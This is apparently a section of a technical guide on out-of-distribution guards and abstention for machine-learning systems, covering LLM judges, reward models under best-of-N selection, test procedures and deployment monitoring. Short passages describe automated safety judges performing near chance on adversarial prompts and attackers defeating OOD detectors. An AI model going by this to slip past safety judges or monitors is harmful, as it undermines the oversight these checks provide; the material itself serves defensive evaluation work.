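A builder who fine-tunes a language model on a known set of examples can again measure distance and support, at least for the fine-tuning data. The model might categorize customer messages or act as a judge of which of two answers is better. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a judge weaker than the system it oversees must be able to detect the limits of its knowledge, so that it can ask for further guidance.

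Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested whether embedding distance helps such a model abstain. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, to choose from a list of options in four tasks, such as sorting news stories. They tested the models on nine shifted datasets, including banking requests with 77 possible categories. Distance to the nearest familiar examples separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 54% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger, where 50% is chance.

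Saeed and colleagues explain that distance from the reference data predicted errors for some shifts but not for others. The banking requests were far from the reference data and hard, while some general-knowledge questions were close to it and the models still answered them wrongly with high confidence. Adding distance to a score based mainly on the model's uncertainty made the error exceed its target more often. Across three target error rates, the number of tests in which this happened rose from 16 to 20 out of 81 for the smaller model, and from 9 to 19 for the larger.

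One threshold on the top-class probability does not carry over between tasks, because a probability of 60% means something different with two options than with 77. When the target error rate was 10%, the error rate with this method exceeded the target in 15 of 27 tests on the smaller model. With a learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones, it exceeded the target in five.

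Their experiment also shows that a strict target requires many graded cases. They accepted a threshold only if they could be 90% confident that the error rate was below the target. If a threshold lets through 100 calibration cases, it can meet a 5% target with at most one error among them. In most runs, no threshold passed on the familiar calibration data, so the system abstained on nearly everything.

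### How many graded examples a judge needs

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial model, JEV, that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. The system keeps JEV's verdict when JEV's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise uses the verdict of a stronger and far more expensive model. With GPT-6 as the stronger model and a threshold of 0.9, the system was right on 93.4% of 1,610 pairs of answers, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much.

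The threshold was less reliable for question types with few graded examples. Li, Miao and colleagues chose it using 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench, a set of hard problems in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. With GPT-5.6 as the stronger model, they arrived at a threshold of 0.7. On new pairs, the system gained 0.8 points on ordinary preferences but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. A minimum-support check should therefore count graded examples of the same question type, just as the floor of 30 contracts applies to each kind of clause.

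Their remedy takes the size of the sample into account. For each graded pair, d is 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only the stronger model is right and 0 otherwise. They accept a threshold only if

average of d − 1.645 · s/√n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d and n the number of graded pairs. With 100 pairs and two more losses than gains, the average is −0.02, which looks acceptable, but the left-hand side is about −0.043, so the rule rejects the threshold. With about 100 graded pairs, this rule cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%, and to under 1% when each type of question had its own threshold. In a live test on 570 new pairs, the system matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, though it had to pass on 74% of them.

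More graded examples can't fix a confidence score that carries no information about whether a judgment is correct. When JEV judged long answers without a reference text, it was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right judgments from its wrong ones. It was also confidently wrong more often when the worse of two answers was written more elaborately. A builder needs to find such question types in testing and send every question of those types to a person or a stronger judge.

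Automated safety judges, which decide whether a model's reply is harmful, have a similar problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested them on replies from models they had not been validated on and on replies to adversarial prompts, which can be garbled and unlike the harmful text the judges were trained on. Many judges performed close to chance, and changing the decision threshold did not fix this. An attacker searches for inputs on which the judge fails, so the judge's error rate on ordinary test data is a poor guide to its error rate under attack.

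### Reward models outside their training comparisons

A reward model scores responses to predict which ones people prefer. It learns from comparisons in which somebody chose the better of two responses. Developers use it to train language models, or to pick the highest-scoring of many generated responses, a method called best-of-N.

Choosing the highest score favours the model's mistakes, as it does with poorly supported actions in offline reinforcement learning. For example, if one response in 200 is wrong but has an unusual feature that gives it a very high score, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 512 responses has that feature. Best-of-N will then pick a wrong response.

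Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, added an OOD penalty to prevent this. They trained a small second network to reproduce the reward model's hidden features on typical responses. Its error tends to be larger on unfamiliar responses, so it serves as the OOD score:

adjusted score = reward − λ · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. They generated up to 512 responses per question with a small Llama model and trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of responses, followed by the accuracy at 512:

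| Question set | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, generating more responses eventually made the results worse, and accuracy on the reasoning questions fell almost to zero. The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best, so using the reward scores there made the results worse.

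Part of the gain may come from formatting. In the example that Yu and colleagues analyse, the response that the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom of the ranking. A guard that detects badly formatted answers is useful, but a wrong answer in the right format may still look typical. Like the penalties in offline reinforcement learning, this one never makes the system abstain.

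Larger versions of the second network reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but protected less well, probably because they also reproduced the features of unfamiliar responses. Using a random network's features instead, as is common in reinforcement learning, worked much less well.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold instead of a penalty. Its reward model compares two responses directly and gets its uncertainty from SNGP, the method that makes a network's uncertainty grow with distance from its training data. Uncertainty was higher on two outside benchmarks than on the training comparisons, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger judge gave better results than sending the same number of random pairs. Random selection is a weak baseline, though, so this doesn't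 show that distance adds anything to the model's ordinary confidence.

Some methods compare pairs of responses because the uncertainty of a single reward-model score is poorly defined. If one reward model scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 6, both prefer the first response by the same margin, but an ensemble of the two would show a large disagreement about each response. A builder who uses an ensemble should therefore measure disagreement about the difference between scores. The choice of uncertainty method may also matter less than the underlying model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common methods for reward models and found that the model's size and starting point had the largest effect on the results.

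## Testing a guard and noticing when it fails

Before testing a guard, a builder has to decide whether it should flag unfamiliar inputs or inputs the model gets wrong. The choice can change which guard looks best.

### Unfamiliar inputs or errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that guards should be tested on how well they catch the model's errors. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong, wherever the input came from.

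One of their examples shows how much the two targets can differ. A network classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, and 80.4% after they brightened the photographs by a factor of two. Suppose a system receives 1,000 photographs of each kind, and its guard rejects all the brightened ones and no others. The guard is a perfect OOD detector, but 804 of the 1,000 answers it withholds are correct. It catches only 196 of the network's 259 errors (76%), missing the 63 on ordinary photographs.

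Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect OOD detector on a larger scale, using the known source of each image. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine OOD sets, of which three had new classes, three had altered images and three had adversarial attacks (small changes designed to make a network fail). They tested two network architectures on each pair, for a total of 54 tests. In most of the tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. These tests should suit the detector best, since every answer to a new class is wrong. On the altered and attacked images, it missed more errors and also discarded many correct answers.

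The 7% is probably too low for most deployed systems, where foreign inputs are rarer. If a model with 95% accuracy receives 1,000 familiar inputs and ten from new classes, it makes about 60 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches only the ten on inputs from new classes.

Six real guards also ranked differently on the two targets. One of them draws boxes around the features of the training examples. Guérin and colleagues improved it by leaving out the few training examples that the network misclassified, because these outliers stretch the boxes. The share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and its precision stayed at 68%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also uses errors as the target. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) discusses the same distinction for aircraft that land using cameras.

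It is also worth testing whether a guard recognises unfamiliar inputs, because a correct answer to an unfamiliar input may be luck, and a test on errors covers only the kinds of input in the test set. Some systems also need to recognise new things for their own sake. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) mentions collecting examples of new categories for further training, and Lu and colleagues mention diseases absent from a diagnostic model's training data.

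*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that the European aviation agency's guidance distinguishes monitors of the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. A camera image can look normal and produce a confident output even though the features the model relies on are missing.

If a guard is meant to prevent errors, the builder should test whether it catches them, using a test set that includes foreign inputs. If an OOD bound also enforces the system's intended operating conditions, the builder should separately test whether it detects violations of those conditions.

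### A test procedure

1. Write down the guard's purpose, the intended coverage and the highest acceptable selective risk.
2. Hold out whole hospitals, sensors or time periods, chosen to match the changes the system will face.
3. Set every threshold on calibration data before looking at any test results.
4. Run the model on every test case, including those the guard withholds, and record whether each answer is right.
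5. Plot the error rate against the OOD score and against the support count.
6. Report the coverage, and the selective risk with its interval.
7. Compare the guard with withholding the same number of cases at random, and with withholding the least confident ones.
8. Calculate the refusal rate for each subgroup, and count how many refusals prevented an error.

Using random rows instead of whole groups in step 2 can put one patient's records in both the training and test data, which makes the model and the guard look better than they would on a new patient. The number of groups also limits what the test can show. Even with 10,000 patients, a test on three hospitals is weak evidence about a fourth.

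In step 5, the error rate should rise as the score rises and as the count falls. If it doesn't rise with the score, the bound withholds answers regardless of their accuracy. The convex hull in the chemical tests did worse, because the compounds it excluded had smaller errors than the ones it kept.

Suppose the test set has 2,000 cases and the model gets 80 of them wrong. The guard withholds 300, which leaves 34 errors among 1,700 accepted answers. The selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted answers, is 2.0%, with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 2.8%. If the acceptable limit is 2.5%, this test hasn't shown that the system meets it, because the interval extends above the limit. The interval assumes independent cases, so it should be wider if errors cluster by hospital.

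Withholding 300 cases at random would leave the risk at about 4%, so the guard is clearly useful. Suppose, though, that withholding the 300 least confident answers leaves only 30 errors. The two methods accept mostly the same cases, so it is fairest to compare the errors that only one of them accepts. If the guard alone accepts 12 errors and the confidence threshold alone accepts eight, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. This result doesn't show which method is better, so the simpler one is the sensible choice unless the guard has another purpose.

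The last step can reveal a problem that the totals hide:

| | Cases | Withheld | Errors among the withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 1,800 | 216 (12%) | 42 |
| Smaller group | 200 | 84 (42%) | 4 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 (15%) | 46 |

About one refusal in five prevents an error in the larger group, compared with one in 21 in the smaller group, so people in the smaller group often lose the model's answer for little benefit. More data from that group, or a separately calibrated threshold, would probably help.

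### Comparing guards across all levels of coverage

A builder who hasn't yet chosen a coverage level needs a measure that doesn't depend on one. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve, the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. Suppose a guard ranks five answers from safest to riskiest, and the third and fifth are wrong. Accepting the first one, two, three, four or five answers gives risks of 0%, 0%, 33%, 25% and 40%, which average 19.7%. A perfect ranking would average 13% and a random one 40%.

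This measure takes the model's accuracy into account, which an AUROC for detecting errors does not. That matters when a guard changes the model. ConfidNet, an add-on network that estimates whether an answer is right, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-100 than Monte Carlo dropout. But averaging over dropout runs made the classifier more accurate, so dropout had the better (lower) area, 6.7% against 7.3%. The average includes levels of coverage that a product would never use, so the final test should still report selective risk at the chosen coverage.

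Jaeger and colleagues used this measure to compare methods from several research fields. These are the areas for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

| Test images | Top-class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties within known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Blur, noise and other corruption | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
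| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance did better only on the new classes from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Across all the datasets, none of the published methods tested beat simple softmax confidence over the whole range of shifts.

They also found that rounding can make softmax confidence look worse at detecting errors than it is. When a network is very sure, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many different probabilities to exactly 1, and their order is lost. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the transformer's AUROC from 94.9% to 85.9%. Using 64-bit arithmetic for the softmax largely solves the problem, so a builder should do this before concluding that a more complicated score is better.

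### Finding groups where the guard trusts wrong answers

An average over all accepted answers can hide a group in which the model is often wrong. A small decision tree trained on held-out cases to predict the model's errors can reveal such groups. Each leaf describes a group in terms of the inputs, such as large molecules with few oxygen atoms.

Chemists applied tree-based error analysis to five published models, three that predict how compounds act on the androgen receptor and two that predict how easily compounds pass through a membrane. The predictions that the applicability domain had wrongly marked as reliable were overwhelmingly in the groups with the highest error rates. Reliability therefore varied a great deal within the domain, although the guard marked everything inside it as reliable.

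This result is partly true by definition, since a wrongly trusted prediction is an error and groups with high error rates contain more errors. More usefully, it shows that a tree can describe these groups, so a builder can exclude them or collect more data on them. Because the groups were found by searching, the builder should measure their error rates again on new cases.

### Why benchmark scores can mislead

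Builders often choose an OOD score from published benchmarks, most of which use images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods on four benchmarks and found that none was consistently best. Some methods that did very well on ImageNet were mediocre on small images, and vice versa.

Much depends on how hard the foreign images are. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, applied 21 detectors to a strong ImageNet classifier and reported the best result for each set of foreign images. The middle column is the FPR95, the share of foreign images accepted:

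| Foreign images | Accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

A builder who tested only on the plants would expect to miss about one foreign image in 80, but on the hardest set the guard missed nearly two in three. The last two rows also show how AUROC can hide a guard's behaviour at its actual threshold. AUROC is slightly higher for Fi-ImageNet-1k than for IN1k-OOD, yet the guard accepts 17 percentage points more of its images. (The best detector can differ between the columns, which may explain part of the gap.)

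Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that had been labeled "electric ray". These images are probably harder to reject than most out-of-distribution inputs because people had already mistaken them for known classes. With so few images, the share accepted has a 95% margin of error of up to 3.9 points, which is too small to explain the difference from the other sets.

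These images also distort the results of other tests that treat the entire validation set as familiar. If a guard flags 35% of the 655, such a test counts about 229 correct flags as false alarms.

The opposite mistake, familiar images in the foreign set, is more common. *Decodable but Not Detectable* cites work by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that in some popular OOD sets more than half the images showed objects from the training classes. The paper also reports a training class labelled as foreign in its own data and proposes a test for this kind of contamination. The test looks for a class that a classifier given the labels can separate with an AUROC near 100%, but for which the best score without labels is below 65%, because ordinary OOD scores treat the class as familiar. In controlled trials, it detected 18 of 20 contaminated sets and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones.

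Foreign images may also differ in style, so a detector can do well by recognising a different camera or drawing technique without recognising new objects. To reduce this problem, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD from 31,807 images collected in the same way as ImageNet. The best of the newer detectors beat the top-class probability by 5.5 points of AUROC on an older benchmark, but none beat it by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD.

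They also tested the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar inputs, so every score should perform at chance. Instead, the detectors consistently rated blurred images as foreign and noisy ones as familiar, so they were responding to image style.

The same experiments help explain why a better OOD score can be worse at preventing errors. The largest logit had a higher AUROC than the top-class probability for recognising new classes (80.5% against 79.8%), but a lower one for detecting errors (84.1% against 86.9%). The two scores ranked the new classes almost identically, but the largest logit rated misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar. This raised its AUROC for recognising new classes and lowered it for detecting errors.

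Zhang and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to style when they counted corrupted and restyled photographs of known classes as familiar. The AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points on the harder foreign images. If a model handles corrupted and restyled photographs well, its builder should include them among the familiar test inputs.

### Tuning on the test outliers

Builders sometimes tune a score on one half of a foreign dataset and test it on the other half. This prevents the score from memorising individual images, but the score can still learn to recognise that particular dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the effect by also testing on a dataset that they had left out of the tuning entirely. These are the average AUROCs:

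| Tuned on foreign images | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for all the network's features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On CIFAR-100, tuning on all the features appeared to improve the score by nearly 14 points, but worsened it by six points on a new dataset. On ImageNet, some of the gain carried over. Examples of out-of-distribution inputs can therefore help, but measuring how much they help requires a test on a completely different dataset.

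Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no such inflation, so that common practice is sound. Tuning anything more flexible requires several foreign datasets, with at least one kept for the final test.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested six methods on photographs of diseased plants and found training instabilities that earlier work had largely not reported. Published FPR95 figures also need checking, because papers differ on which images they count as positives. Zhang and colleagues count foreign images as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images flagged when the guard catches 95% of the foreign ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues count familiar images as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of foreign images accepted when the guard accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

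### Signs of failure in use

A guard that passed its tests can stop working after deployment. These are some common signs, with causes worth checking first:

| Sign | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| The flag rate jumps overnight | A changed unit, sensor, form or software version |
| The flag rate rises over months | Gradual change in the inputs, or a worn sensor |
| Almost no flags after a known change | A score that can't detect the change, a disconnected guard, or missing values replaced by averages |
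| Errors cluster just inside the bound | A bound that is too loose |
| Errors cluster just above the support floor | A floor that is too low, or counts inflated by duplicates |
| Errors rise but the flag rate does not | A change in the correct answers for familiar inputs |
| Reviewers confirm nearly every withheld answer | A guard that is too strict, or reviewers who have stopped checking |

The sixth sign is easy to miss. If a new treatment halves the risk of a complication, for example, patients look the same as before but the model's estimates are now too high. Out-of-distribution bounds and minimum-support thresholds depend only on the inputs, so neither can detect the change.

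Small changes in the flag rate may be due to chance. If a guard flags 5% of 1,000 inputs a day, the daily total averages 50 with a standard deviation of about 7, so a day with 60 flags is unremarkable. Ten days in a row with 60 flags would be 4.6 standard deviations above the expected total, so the builder should investigate. The builder should compare against the rate measured in the first weeks of normal use, because the true false-alarm rate may differ from its 5% target.

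A low flag rate is harder to interpret, since it can mean either that the inputs are fine or that the guard is broken. The builder can check by regularly submitting a fixed set of inputs that the guard should stop, such as faulty readings or unrelated images. If these inputs start to pass, something in the system has changed.

Errors among accepted answers go unnoticed unless someone checks those answers. People usually review only the withheld cases, so the builder also needs to check a random sample of accepted ones. Checking 100 a week finds about two errors if the selective risk is 2%, and about four if it doubles. In a single week that difference could easily be chance, but over ten weeks it becomes 20 against 40, which is fairly clear. If ten weeks is too long to wait, the builder needs a larger weekly sample. Checking extra cases near the threshold helps show whether the bound or floor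 is in the right place, but the builder should leave these out when estimating the overall error rate.

Guérin and colleagues suggest calling a batch of inputs OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a limit set by the user. This definition suits this kind of monitoring and avoids having to decide whether each photograph is too bright or too blurred, but it requires knowing the correct answers for a sample of every batch.

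### Inputs made to look familiar

The tests above assume that nobody is trying to get past the guard. As with automated safety judges, good results on ordinary inputs are little evidence that the guard will stop an attacker. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that deliberate attacks can easily defeat existing OOD detectors, and that adding a detector gives attackers another component to target. For example, an attacker could overwhelm human reviewers by making ordinary inputs look out-of-distribution. Scores that use stored training features, such as nearest-neighbour distance, can also expose information about the training examples.

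Certified methods prove that no change below a certain size can get a flagged input accepted. Nearest-neighbour distance gives a simple example. Moving an input by some amount can't change its distance to any training example by more than that amount. Query C in the toy set has a score of 1.6, so with a bound of 0.5 an attacker has to move it by at least 1.1. In general,

smallest change that could succeed ≥ (score − bound) / L

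where L is the most that the score can change per unit of change in the input. For raw nearest-neighbour distance, L is 1. If a network computes the features first and can stretch distances tenfold, L is 10, and the same margin rules out only changes smaller than 0.11.

This guarantee covers only inputs that the guard already flags, and only changes smaller than the certified size. Assuming small changes in pixel values is reasonable when an attacker needs an image to look unaltered to a person. But an attacker who can submit any number can replace 3.0 with −0.6 and pass as query A. Protection against that has to come from outside the guard, such as from signed sensor readings or a second measurement.

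### When to recompute the thresholds

Some changes require new thresholds immediately. Retraining a neural network changes its features, so the old distances and bound no longer apply. Changing how inputs are scaled or how missing values are filled in has a similar effect. New training data changes the support counts, but the floor can stay the same if the tolerated error hasn't changed. If the cost of a review or an error changes, the confidence threshold should change too, even if the model is the same.

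When the flag rate rises, the builder should find the cause and check the model's accuracy on the newly flagged inputs before raising the bound. If the model is accurate on images from a new scanner, for example, it is reasonable to add checked examples from that scanner to the calibration set. If the model is inaccurate on them, raising the bound would only let its errors through unflagged.

Automatic recalibration is risky for the same reason. Suppose the system resets its bound each month to accept 95% of that month's inputs while a sensor gradually drifts. The flag rate stays at 5%, so it doesn't reveal the drift. Comparing each month's inputs with a fixed set of original calibration cases would reveal it.

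Recalibrating only on accepted inputs causes the opposite problem, because the guard rejects more familiar inputs after each update. If the first bound accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and each new bound accepts 95% of those the previous one accepted, the guard accepts only 57% of familiar inputs after ten updates. The calibration set should therefore include flagged inputs that reviewers have confirmed as familiar.

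Before switching to new thresholds, the builder can run them alongside the old ones without letting them affect decisions. The cases where the two sets disagree are the most useful to check by hand, because they are the only ones the change will affect.
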